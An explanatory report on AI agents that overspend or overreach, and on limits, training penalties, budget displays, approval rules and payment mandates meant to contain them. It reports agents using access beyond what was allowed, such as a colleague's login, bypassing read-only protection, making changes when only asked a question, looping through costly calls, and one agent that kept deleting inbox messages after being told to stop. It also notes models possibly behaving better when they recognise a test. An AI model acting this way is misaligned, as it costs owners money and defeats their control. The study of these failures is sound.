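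In the larger test, the software around the model made more difference than the wording did. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding product that tends to ask before it continues. Qu and colleagues had switched off the products' usual approval prompts, so these are not the rates a normal user would see. Their automatic scoring was also strict. It flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags.

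A model may also recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from real work. They took 100 coding sessions from public projects and cut each one off partway through. A second model then played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test played the agent. The tested models made remarks that might have expressed suspicion of a test in only five of 900 audits.

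Lim and Neo steered each session towards one of three situations and ran all of them with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Situation | What counted as going too far | Sessions out of 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| A file the agent needs is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 |

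The 31 came from Kimi K3. In one session, the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change was, and the agent made the change and reported that it was feasible. However, some flagged edits touched only comments or notes. A human reviewer who ignored such edits agreed with the automatic judge in seven of ten cases. The figures for the colleague's login may be too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login.

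The high figures for read-only files are hard to interpret on their own because programmers often find that a file is read-only by accident and fix it, and an agent could reasonably do the same. Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the protection completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. Most sessions across all three situations contained nothing alarming, and the models' average scores for overeagerness were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10.

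### From files to money

Neither coding study includes a purchase. Qu and colleagues tested 24 kinds of overreach, involving things such as files, passwords, settings, software packages and messages. An owner can't use the rates of these kinds of overreach to estimate how often an agent will overspend.

Some of the situations do come close to a spending decision. The colleague's login resembles the metered key in the Codex case. An agent that rewrites files when the user only asked a question also uses tokens on work nobody requested. If the shop owner asks why the website is slow and the agent rebuilds the product pages, the owner pays for the rebuilding and perhaps again for undoing it.

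Spending is usually a matter of degree, whereas an agent either deletes the passwords or doesn't. Almost any owner would object to the deletion, but owners would disagree about an agent buying a $40 monitoring tool. Because people agree on most of the boundaries in the coding results, those results probably make spending limits look easier to infer than they are.

A broader test, also without any spending, supports the same conclusion. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave sixteen models 205 everyday phone tasks with requirements the user hadn't mentioned. The best model met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of tasks. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the models are now old.

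### Following a limit and inferring one

A model that keeps to a written limit may still miss an unwritten one. In the payment tasks, models that were better at keeping to written limits were sometimes worse at inferring unwritten ones, which suggests that the two skills don't depend on a single general ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in every budget task but in only 27% of the tasks with dishonest sellers, while Beam 1.0 succeeded in 85% of the budget tasks and 62% of those with dishonest sellers. The strongest models did well at both, so the skills can improve together.

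The read-only files provide similar evidence from a single change of wording. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the protection more often than the other two models when there was no written rule, but never did so once the rule was added. It could have complied without the rule, but it had treated the protection as a fault to repair.

Written limits also differ in how easy they are to follow. An agent can check a price ceiling by comparing two numbers, and the shopping models almost never exceeded it. Shimizu and colleagues also gave the models a short list of written rules based on each person's answers, such as confirming first when the shop takes no returns. Without the list, the models bought without asking in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase. With it, the range fell to between 11% and 48%. All sixteen models improved, by 35 percentage points on average.

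The lists also led the models to miss 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%. The test was easier than real use, because each list summarised the person's answers to the same cases, whereas an owner's rules have to cover purchases that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why one default can't fit everyone

An agent with no instructions about spending needs a default. Even in the easiest case, where everything favoured buying, the best single default would be to always confirm first, and it would match only 33 of the 63 answers. Always buying would match 26.

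For an occasional purchase, asking is the better default, since an unnecessary question takes the shopper a minute or two and returning an unwanted item costs about $8. For an agent that makes twenty small purchases a day, the time spent answering questions adds up.

Changing the model or rewording the instruction doesn't remove the problem. In the shopping study, these changes mainly affected how often the agent bought, but people disagreed about which purchases it should make. One person may let an agent buy anything returnable, while another may care only about the price. A more cautious agent would block some purchases that each of them wanted, and it could still make the ones they objected to.

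## Why do agents overspend, and can training or prompting correct it?

People may disagree about a $40 monitoring tool, but nobody would have wanted the accounting agent to make 15,000 calls about one faulty record, so a misjudged preference can't explain a run like that. The other possible causes are training that rewards success and ignores cost, persistence learned on hard tasks, inability to see prices or the running total, vague requests, and settings that call for maximum effort or many subagents. The evidence is strongest for requests and settings, because a user can change either one and measure the difference in the bill.

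### Rewards that leave out the cost

According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), recent reinforcement learning methods for teaching models to use tools typically reward a correct final answer and control excess only by capping the number of tool calls. Calls below the cap carry no penalty, so an agent trained this way has no incentive to stop making them.

Some rewards favour extra tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) discusses a reward for coverage, the share of necessary tool calls that the agent made. Each additional call might be necessary, so without a penalty for excess, the agent does best by making many calls.

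The same kind of reward could produce persistence. If every training task has a solution, an agent never gains by giving up, and even an attempt with a 0.2% chance of success is better than stopping. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, that the model can be "proactive and persistent", but the link to training remains an inference. A proper test would train two otherwise identical agents, one only on solvable tasks, and compare how long they kept trying. The training in *Synthesize and Reward* includes tasks that need no tools, and the agent earns the full reward on those only if it makes no tool calls.

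AI companies publish little about the rewards used to train their leading models, but they evidently care about token use. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort outperformed GPT-5.5 at high effort on the Agents' Last Exam test. However, a model can become more economical with tokens and still overspend on rented servers, because token counts don't include server use.

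### What a vague request costs

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured how much a task's description affects the cost. Smékal prepared twelve descriptions of each of five bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The full version had eight sections, including acceptance scenarios, which state what should happen in a particular situation. The barest had only a heading and a plain prose account of what the user needed. The model Kimi K3 worked from each description 15 times at each of three effort levels, for a total of 2,700 runs.

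Cutting the full description to plain prose raised spending on tokens by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%, with no measurable change in how often the agent fixed the bug. The 90% interval for the rise in spending is wide, from 5.1% to 58.7%, because one bug cost 115% more to fix while the other four cost 13% to 24% more. Without that one bug, the average rise would be about 18%.

The cost of identical reruns had a geometric standard deviation of about 1.34, whichever description the agent had, so roughly two-thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the typical run. With this spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found. Chance therefore changes the cost about as much as a vague description does. An owner who tried each wording once couldn't tell which was cheaper, and would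 need roughly ten runs of each to see a 30% difference.

Concrete detail seems to matter more than length. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of steps by 7%, while removing the success criteria, which state the same requirement in general terms, made no measurable difference. At low effort, the cheapest realistic description for four of the five bugs was the raw output of a failing test, which a busy programmer might paste in. The shop owner would probably pay less for "the product page takes nine seconds to load and should take two" than for "find out why the website is slow", because the agent can measure both numbers.

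OpenAI's advice to shorten prompts is consistent with this, because it recommends removing repeated instructions and unneeded examples, whereas Smékal removed information about the task. In a sample of internal tests, OpenAI found that leaner standing instructions cut token use by 41% to 66% and raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%.

Vagueness of this kind can't account for the largest bills. Even in the outlier, the cost only doubled, while JertLinc's bill was more than a thousand times the $5 that DN42's members thought enough. The study shows how leaving out details of the work affects cost, with one model and five tasks. None of its descriptions stated a spending limit, so it doesn't test the effect of leaving out the budget.

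### Effort settings and subagents

Many models have a setting for how much reasoning to do. In Smékal's runs, raising it from the lowest level to the highest increased the average cost from 11.7 to 56.1 cents. On four of the five bugs, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across all three levels combined, so the highest level can have improved on the lowest by at most about 6 percentage points. OpenAI suggests starting at medium effort for GPT-5.6 and using the "max" level only for the hardest work. The Codex developer had run all ten sessions at the highest setting.

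OpenAI says that on ChatGPT's top setting, Ultra, the model uses the highest effort and may also start subagents without being asked when parallel work would noticeably improve speed or quality. Each subagent uses the main agent's model and effort level unless someone specifies otherwise. OpenAI had written in earlier Codex documentation that the agent started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Someone who picks Ultra because a question is hard may not realise that they have also agreed to pay for any subagents the model starts.

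OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains to developers when GPT-5.6 should use subagents. They suit work that divides into independent parts, such as comparing several documents or checking different possible causes of a failure. One agent is better when each step depends on the last, when the task fits in one short run, or when several agents would be changing the same files. The slow website fits both descriptions. Separate agents could examine the database, the images and the network at the same time, but one agent might find the cause just by checking the database log.

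By default, up to three GPT-5.6 subagents can work at once. This limits how fast they spend but not the total, because OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many subagents the model starts during a run or how many layers of them it creates. A developer can add an instruction that forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, or one that allows them when they would "materially improve speed or quality", which doesn't mention price. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is good at deciding how many subagents to start, and that instructions make it more likely to start them only where the extra tokens would improve the result, but it gives no figures for either claim.

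Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a feature in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and carried on after they had enough material. Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, and wrote rules for this into their instructions.

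| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided jobs | No figure given |

Anthropic says the rules help keep agents from putting too much effort into simple questions, but it published no before-and-after measurements. It also found that vague requests between agents waste effort. When the lead agent told subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on sources and the limits of its task.

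Anthropic had a good reason to build a system that uses many tokens. On its internal research test, the team of agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Bai and colleagues found little benefit from extra tokens, but they were comparing repeated attempts at the same coding task, and breadth helps more in research than in repairing one bug. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent about four times as many. A system designed to use that many tokens on hard questions needs a way to use fewer on easy ones.

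### Putting a price on effort during training

If the reward ignores cost, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Training then maximises the average value of

*R* = *S* − *λC*,

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *C* is the cost in dollars, and *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily each dollar counts. Suppose an agent meets an easy task and a hard one. It can make a quick or a thorough attempt at the easy task, and can attempt the hard one or give up immediately.

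| Choice | Chance of success | Cost | Average reward, *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.1 | *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, quick attempt | 90% | $0.20 | 0.90 | **0.88** | **0.86** |
| Easy task, thorough attempt | 95% | $1.00 | **0.95** | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hard task, attempt | 30% | $2.00 | **0.30** | **0.10** | −0.10 |
| Hard task, give up | 0% | $0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

Without a penalty, the agent is thorough on the easy task and attempts the hard one. With a penalty of 0.1, it saves money on the easy task and still attempts the hard one. At 0.2, it does better by giving up on the hard task.

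A single *λ* values every success equally, at 1/*λ* dollars, which is $10 when *λ* is 0.1 and $5 when it is 0.2. The hard task costs $6.67 per success on average, so giving up is right if a success is worth $5 but badly wrong if it is worth $200, like the diagnosis of the shop's website.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes small models trained to decide when to call on outside computation, under penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the study's own scale. With the smallest penalty, the model gradually moved towards more expensive calls. With the largest, training began to discourage some runs that had succeeded. Even so, the larger trained model matched Qwen3-14B on a set of hard problems, solving 22.19% at 1.4 times lower serving cost.

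The timing of the penalty matters too. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

An agent can also avoid a penalty for overspending by quitting early. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore penalises a wrong answer both for exceeding the budget and for leaving it unused. This removes the reward for quitting early, but it may encourage the model to use up its budget on a question it can't answer.

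*CARE-PO* (2026) multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor, instead of subtracting a penalty for each tool call as the formula above does. With subtraction, if the penalty is 0.1 per call, a success after twelve calls scores −0.2 and a failure after one call scores −0.1, so the failure ranks higher. Multiplication ranks every success above every failure. In the simplest version, however, all failures score zero regardless of how many calls the agent made, so the reward doesn't favor abandoning a hopeless record after ten attempts over abandoning it after 15,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent with a separate penalty for repeated searches, which addresses loops more directly.

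A flat penalty per call also punishes agents for calls that large tasks need. *CARE-PO* divides the number of calls by an estimate of how many the task requires. *Synthesize and Reward* allows 1.5 times as many calls as the known solution uses, so an agent can make six calls without penalty on a task that needs four. Developers can make these adjustments in training because they have a solution or an estimate to compare with, but the shop owner has neither.

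*RideWay* (2026) uses penalties that come closer to what people mind. It estimates them from people's preferences between successful runs of the same task, rather than setting them by hand, with one penalty for an extra tool call and another for an extra turn of conversation. Because both runs in each pair succeeded, the comparisons show how much people dislike waste, but not how many extra calls or turns they would accept to turn a failure into a success. Whatever penalties developers choose, the habit of using less may not carry over to other work, as Lin and colleagues found when they trained models to estimate their budgets.

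### Showing the agent its budget

Prompting is cheaper than training and works on existing models. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a short note, called Budget Tracker, after each tool result. It listed how many searches and page visits the agent had used and how many it had left. The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, and the cost covers both tokens and tools.

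| Budget display | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

With the display and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had without the display at a limit of 100, for 31.3% less money. At a limit of 10, the display helped the agent use its budget well but raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Each extra correct answer gained by adding the display cost about 64 cents, compared with about $2 for each one gained by raising the limit from 10 to 100 without it. These differences are small, the model is old, and the accuracy figures vary by a point or so between runs.

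The agent without a display mostly did too little. Allowed 100 searches, it stopped after about 14 on average, although nearly nine in ten of its answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it believed either that it had a sufficient answer or that it was stuck. This counts against the idea that agents overspend mainly because they can't see the running total. Hidden prices are also a weak explanation for the DN42 scan, since Amazon's rates are public.

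Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, use the remaining budget to control the search directly. Their program keeps several partial lines of work open, and the model scores each new step by how much it added. Scoring the progress of one step is meant to counter the model's tendency to overrate its work as a whole. The program then chooses which line to continue, giving each a weight of

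*V*^(1/*r*),

where *V* is the line's current value and *r* is the share of the budget that remains, for tokens or tool calls, whichever is lower.

The program explores less as its budget runs down. Suppose one line has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the exponent is 1 and the program continues the better line 67% of the time. With half left, the exponent is 2 and this rises to 80%. With a tenth left, the exponent is 10 and the program almost never tries the weaker line.

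Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require several linked facts, using two families of models. On a low budget, it outperformed a method that ran independent attempts in parallel and had four times the resources. Only successful tool calls count against the tool budget, which would matter outside question answering. The accounting agent's failed calls would not have counted, so only the limit on output tokens would have stopped it.

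Agents can use a budget poorly even when they can see it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label and far too few tokens to read each one, so the agents had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as a small model. They could check their remaining time and tokens at any time. In 31 of 60 runs, they did worse than a fixed script that spent the same number of tokens on labelling a random sample and training a small model on it. The script used a different model for labelling, which may explain part of the gap. Among the best results, Claude Opus 5 kept about 82% of the score it achieved by reading items one at a time when judging how well products matched shoppers' searches, for $26 instead of an estimated $17,273.

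### A controller that buys computation

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates deciding what to do next from doing the work. A controller directs other model calls, known as workers, by repeating four stages. It updates a short account of what the run has established, proposes possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to a worker with the relevant earlier results. It proposes steps without seeing the budget, so that a promising idea gets considered even if it would use a lot of the budget. The method resembles Russell and Wefald's theory of the value of computation, except that the controller makes a rough judgement in words instead of calculating a value. Dahal and colleagues didn't train the controller, and its own calls count against the budget.

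On ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 model calls, the controller's programs passed an average of 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 58.0% for Codex. A simpler agent, which used the same workers but chose each step in a single call, scored 63.7%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the controller's lead was much smaller. It scored 67.2%, compared with 65.5% for Claude Code and 65.3% for the simpler agent. On three reasoning benchmarks, the controller beat the simpler agent by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points.

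Dahal and colleagues mainly solved the problem of an agent stopping too soon on a long, difficult job, but the controller doesn't save money. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after some 216 calls, about 18% of its allowance. The controller used most of the allowance, scoring 7.8 points higher with roughly five times as many calls. With Opus 4.8 and an allowance of 400 calls, the simpler agent scored 62.7% and the controller only 56.6%, probably because the controller's deliberation used up calls that the workers needed.

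### When nobody has stated a budget

The budget display, the tree search and Meta's controller all start from a number someone has supplied. An owner who says "find out why the website is slow" hasn't supplied one. Some 2026 work tries to set the effort without such a number.

*Ares* (2026) adds a small model that reads the history of the run and predicts the lowest effort level the next step needs. Because the main model stays the same, the agent can keep using its cached history, which it would lose by switching to a cheaper model.

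*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that models still have difficulty choosing an effort level from the task description alone, before the work begins. High effort generally solved more tasks but failed on some that low effort had solved, so even the highest setting doesn't reliably succeed.

The same study describes a simple alternative: start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. At Smékal's average costs of 11.7 and 56.1 cents, this is cheaper than starting at the highest level as long as the low-effort attempt succeeds more than about 21% of the time. The method requires a reliable check. The agent can check a repair to the website by timing the page again, but it has no reliable check for a report on a competitor.

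OpenAI says GPT-5.6 can better infer the "intended level of work" from context, but gives no measurement. It still advises developers to state what each kind of request permits. Its sample policy tells the model to inspect and report when the user asks for a diagnosis, make changes only when the user asks for a change or repair, and get confirmation before any purchase. Under that policy, an agent asked why the website is slow would report what it found and not rebuild the product pages.

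These methods estimate how much effort the work needs, which can differ greatly from what the owner would pay for it. An agent could choose the lowest adequate effort at every step and still take 5,000 steps, because it never compares the total with what a faster website is worth to the shop.

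## Should limits be inferred, stated, asked for or enforced?

The agent could make that comparison itself, if it can work out what a faster website is worth. Otherwise the owner can write a limit into the request, have the agent ask before it spends, or set a hard cap that stops spending once the total reaches it. None of these works well alone, but they fail in different ways, so there is good reason to combine them.

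### Leaving it to the agent

The case for inferring limits is that nobody can list everything a task might use up. An agent that understands why the owner wants the website fixed can turn down a $90 tool that wouldn't help, even though a $100 limit would allow it. It can also see that it shouldn't write to thirty strangers, even though no rule mentions them. Inferring limits also requires no effort from the owner, who delegated the task to save effort.

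Models can be good at identifying actions that fall outside a task. In a study by Yan, a model reviewed 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. It flagged all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks and only three that the tasks required.

It is harder for an agent to judge how much money it may spend, and an owner can't easily predict its errors. In the payment tests, two Claude models treated repeat charges in opposite ways, and a client could not easily have known this beforehand. Experience with one agent may not help with the next, as the Codex developer found after years with a more cautious product.

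### Writing it down

Writing down a limit takes only a sentence, and models that miss an unstated expectation often respect it once it is in the instructions. A written limit also gives both sides something to refer to if they disagree about the bill.

The writer of a rule has to foresee the route the agent will take, and the Codex developer didn't. A rule about the consequence would have covered more than a rule about one product. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer now instructs the agent not to use any metered services or make paid external calls, and to record its progress and stop when it reaches a usage limit.

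A person or program still has to recognise which actions have that consequence. Yan built a program that reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and sorts them by what they can do, such as spend or delete. On a deliberately difficult set of tools, a simulated ban on each kind of action missed 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. When the program referred uncertain cases to the user, misses fell to 11%, but needless interruptions and blocks rose to 7%.

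An agent can also ignore a rule in its prompt. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

### Asking, and answering in advance

Asking leaves the decision with the person who pays, who can then approve things they would never have thought to put in a rule. The common objection is that people who get too many prompts stop reading them. Yan's August 2026 study tested whether standing rules, which let people answer once for a whole category of actions, solve this problem.

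The participants were 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, which included email, an airport trip and some purchases. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and counted as overreach, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, the reviewing model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions outside those categories ran automatically.

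| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed first | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, with setup |

Participants who wrote rules let through the most overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than those who approved every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved could easily be due to chance. All three groups felt about equally in control.

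The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions that they covered. But participants approved 67% of the overreach actions that their "ask" rules referred back to them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

The wariest people had already chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt, which may explain part of that difference. It can't explain all of it, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreach went through in this group. Yan's data don't show why people became more willing to approve.

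The results also fit poorly with the common objection that prompts cause fatigue, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. But the whole session lasted about eleven minutes, and fatigue may take weeks to develop.

Yan's definition of overreach was strict. Of 109 people who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, 98 approved it, and someone who approves a lounge pass may simply want one. But the rules brought the outcome no closer to people's previously stated preferences than the model's review did. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was even larger in the original sample.

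The study's biggest weakness on spending limits is that its rule about money had no amounts. "Ask" applied equally to a 50-cent fee and a $500 ticket, so the results can't show how well people would manage with a rule such as "ask me above $20".

### What a hard cap can and can't do

A hard cap does not depend on the model's behavior. It works equally well on an agent that has misread the request and on one stuck in a loop, as long as the cap applies to the account being charged.

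A cap can also stop useful work just before it finishes, and it permits any amount of waste below the limit. If the Codex developer's $600 monthly limit had actually stopped spending, it would have saved at most $212 of the $453 that the session spent, because the July bill came to $812. It might also have shut down the developer's own application until August, since the application read its key from the same file.

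The limit only sent notifications, so the developer wants OpenAI either to make such limits stop spending or to label them as advisory, which seems a modest request.

Delayed billing data is a more general problem for enforced limits. AWS updates the figures in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. A customer can have AWS block new resources automatically when a budget runs out, but the block relies on the same late figures and doesn't by itself switch off machines already running.

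The damage depends on how fast the agent spends. The table shows how much money it would spend before a warning arrived, assuming a steady rate and no intervention.

| Spending rate | Warning after 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forgotten server, $2 an hour | $0.17 | $2 | $24 | $48 |
| DN42 agent, about $272 an hour on average | $23 | $272 | $3,300 | $6,500 |
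| Accounting agent, at least $50,000 an hour | $4,200 | $50,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |

A daily update is frequent enough for the forgotten server but too slow to be useful for the accounting agent. Some of the delay is a design choice. The data company Snowflake lets customers shorten the interval between budget updates to one hour but charges more for the computing this takes, according to its *Cost management* (2025).

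The agent's own log can't fill the gap, because it can miss spending by programs the agent starts. When the Codex session reached its subscription limit, the product let the developer wait or pay. Nobody chose to pay, but the programs the session had written never triggered that prompt. Logging on the metered account was off and couldn't be applied retroactively, so the developer had no sample requests to give OpenAI's support staff when they asked.

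### Limits on the account

Because cost figures arrive late, a limit that must work within minutes has to control something other than cost. If an account can spend at most *s* dollars an hour, and the owner discovers and stops a problem after *d* hours, the loss is at most *s* × *d*. The owner has little control over billing delay but a lot of control over *s*. An account limited to two servers at 5 cents an hour each can lose at most $2.40 on them in a day.

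InfoQ reports that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, advises giving the agent a separate account in which AWS refuses to start expensive types of machine, and setting an alert for when anything large starts. AWS records the creation of a machine within minutes, but the cost may take a day to appear. InfoQ also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only with the AI models the job needs.

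InfoQ concludes that these controls would have blocked the DN42 agent's requests. They would certainly have blocked its 48-processor machines, but a ban on large machines doesn't limit the number of small ones. The agent ordered its whole set of machines repeatedly, so the account would also have needed a limit on quantity. Network traffic costs extra and needs its own limit.

Giving the agent its own key lets the owner see exactly what the agent spent, which the Codex developer couldn't do for Google's bill. It also lets the owner cap the agent's spending without taking down the live website. The agent should run under a user account that can't read other keys, because keeping them out of its working folder isn't enough. In a later correction, the developer said the key had been in the project's top folder, several levels above the session's own.

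The simplest allowance for a single task is a prepaid balance, without the automatic top-ups that the Codex developer's account had.

All this suits a company with an engineer better than the owner of a small shop, who may never have opened these settings. For most people, the provider's defaults will matter more.

### Mandates in payment systems

Payment companies have begun to attach the limit to the payment. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is now developing it further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of its principles, so a guess about what the user would accept doesn't count as permission.

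Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 but will be busy when they go on sale. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts an open mandate, a record of the conditions for the purchase. The user approves the mandate on a trusted screen. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, no language model may control that screen, and the mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.

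Once the agent has found tickets, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions. The company that holds the card details checks the payment and releases a means of paying only if the payment passes. Both run these checks with ordinary code, so an agent can't use persuasion to get around them. A merchant who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

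The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can cover the size of a payment, the merchants and cards allowed, the dates, how often the agent may pay and the total budget. In the specification's example, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it spends $199. The payment is valid even if a $120 item would have done as well. The specification defines the maximum payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it doesn't state a unit for the budget, so a developer who guesses wrong could set a limit a hundred times too high.

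A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment, because someone has to keep a running total. Suppose two copies of an agent share a $100 budget and have spent $60. If both check the total at the same moment and each then spends $40, their total spending reaches $140. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed permission can't prevent this by itself, and proposes reserving the money before an agent acts. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service that could track cumulative limits, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

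In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a scheme developed with Google and compatible with AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. According to the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (Mastercard, 2026), a user who is present approves the final price, and that approval lasts about 15 minutes. A user who delegates the decision sets conditions that last between 24 hours and 30 days. Software can enforce the amount and the merchant, but the brand, colour and size are included only for information. The scheme is therefore strictest about price, and the models in the shopping study already stayed within a price ceiling when they had one.

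In one example in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), a customer asks for a list of school supplies for under $100 in total. An executive explains in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* that Visa stores the approved instruction in its network and compares the transaction with it. Before an agent can create an instruction, Visa normally also requires the customer to set up a passkey, which ties approvals to their device.

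Visa's system can't accept an instruction without a limit. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a copy of Visa's developer guidance, requires an expiry time and an amount above which Visa should decline the transaction, but the customer's own words are optional. If the customer hasn't given an amount, the agent may propose one, and the customer may accept whatever figure appears on the screen.

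Mandates also work only when there is a checkout, and a cloud provider charges for machines after the customer has used them. A mandate could have blocked the $6,531 charge to JertLinc's card, but JertLinc would still have owed AWS the money.

### Bounded authorisation

Bounded authorisation is permission to spend up to a stated amount on a stated task without asking again. A member of OpenAI's forum suggested it for Codex in reply to the developer's post, arguing that people would soon click through a plain warning. It can combine all four arrangements. For the slow website, the owner might set it up like this.

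| Part | What the owner writes | What limits the loss if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | "Spend up to $40 finding out why the website is slow: $30 on tokens and $10 on anything else." | A prepaid key for tokens, and a separate cloud account that can run only two servers at 10 cents an hour each |
| Report | "When you've used $10 of tokens, stop and tell me what you've found and what the next step would cost." | The key holds only $10 until the owner adds the other $20 |
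| Change of payment | "If you need a different key, card, account or plan, stop and ask, whatever the amount." | The agent's user account can't read any other keys |

If each question takes $1 worth of the owner's time, an agent that asked before each of 40 paid steps would use $40 worth, as much as the whole allowance. A single report would use $1 worth. The two servers together cost $4.80 a day, so the owner has about two days to notice a forgotten one before the cost matters.

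If the task goes well, the agent reads the database log, finds the nine-second query and reports it after spending about $1 of its $40 allowance. Leaving the rest unspent still depends on inference, because the agent has to treat the allowance as a limit and not as a target. The shopping models mostly bought at any price under the ceiling, which suggests that many agents would get this wrong. Having the agent report back early reduces unnecessary spending.

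If the agent finds nothing in the logs, it stops at $10 and proposes the $150 load test. The owner declines because the test isn't worth that much to them. They have spent $10 and know which causes to rule out.

When the agent runs out of tokens and comes across the live shop's key, the rule about payment applies from the first request. A $40 limit would take effect later, because at 24 cents a request, the average in the Codex case, it would take 167 requests to reach it. The agent should ask before switching to another account, even when the switch is cheap, because the owner's other limits may not cover that account.

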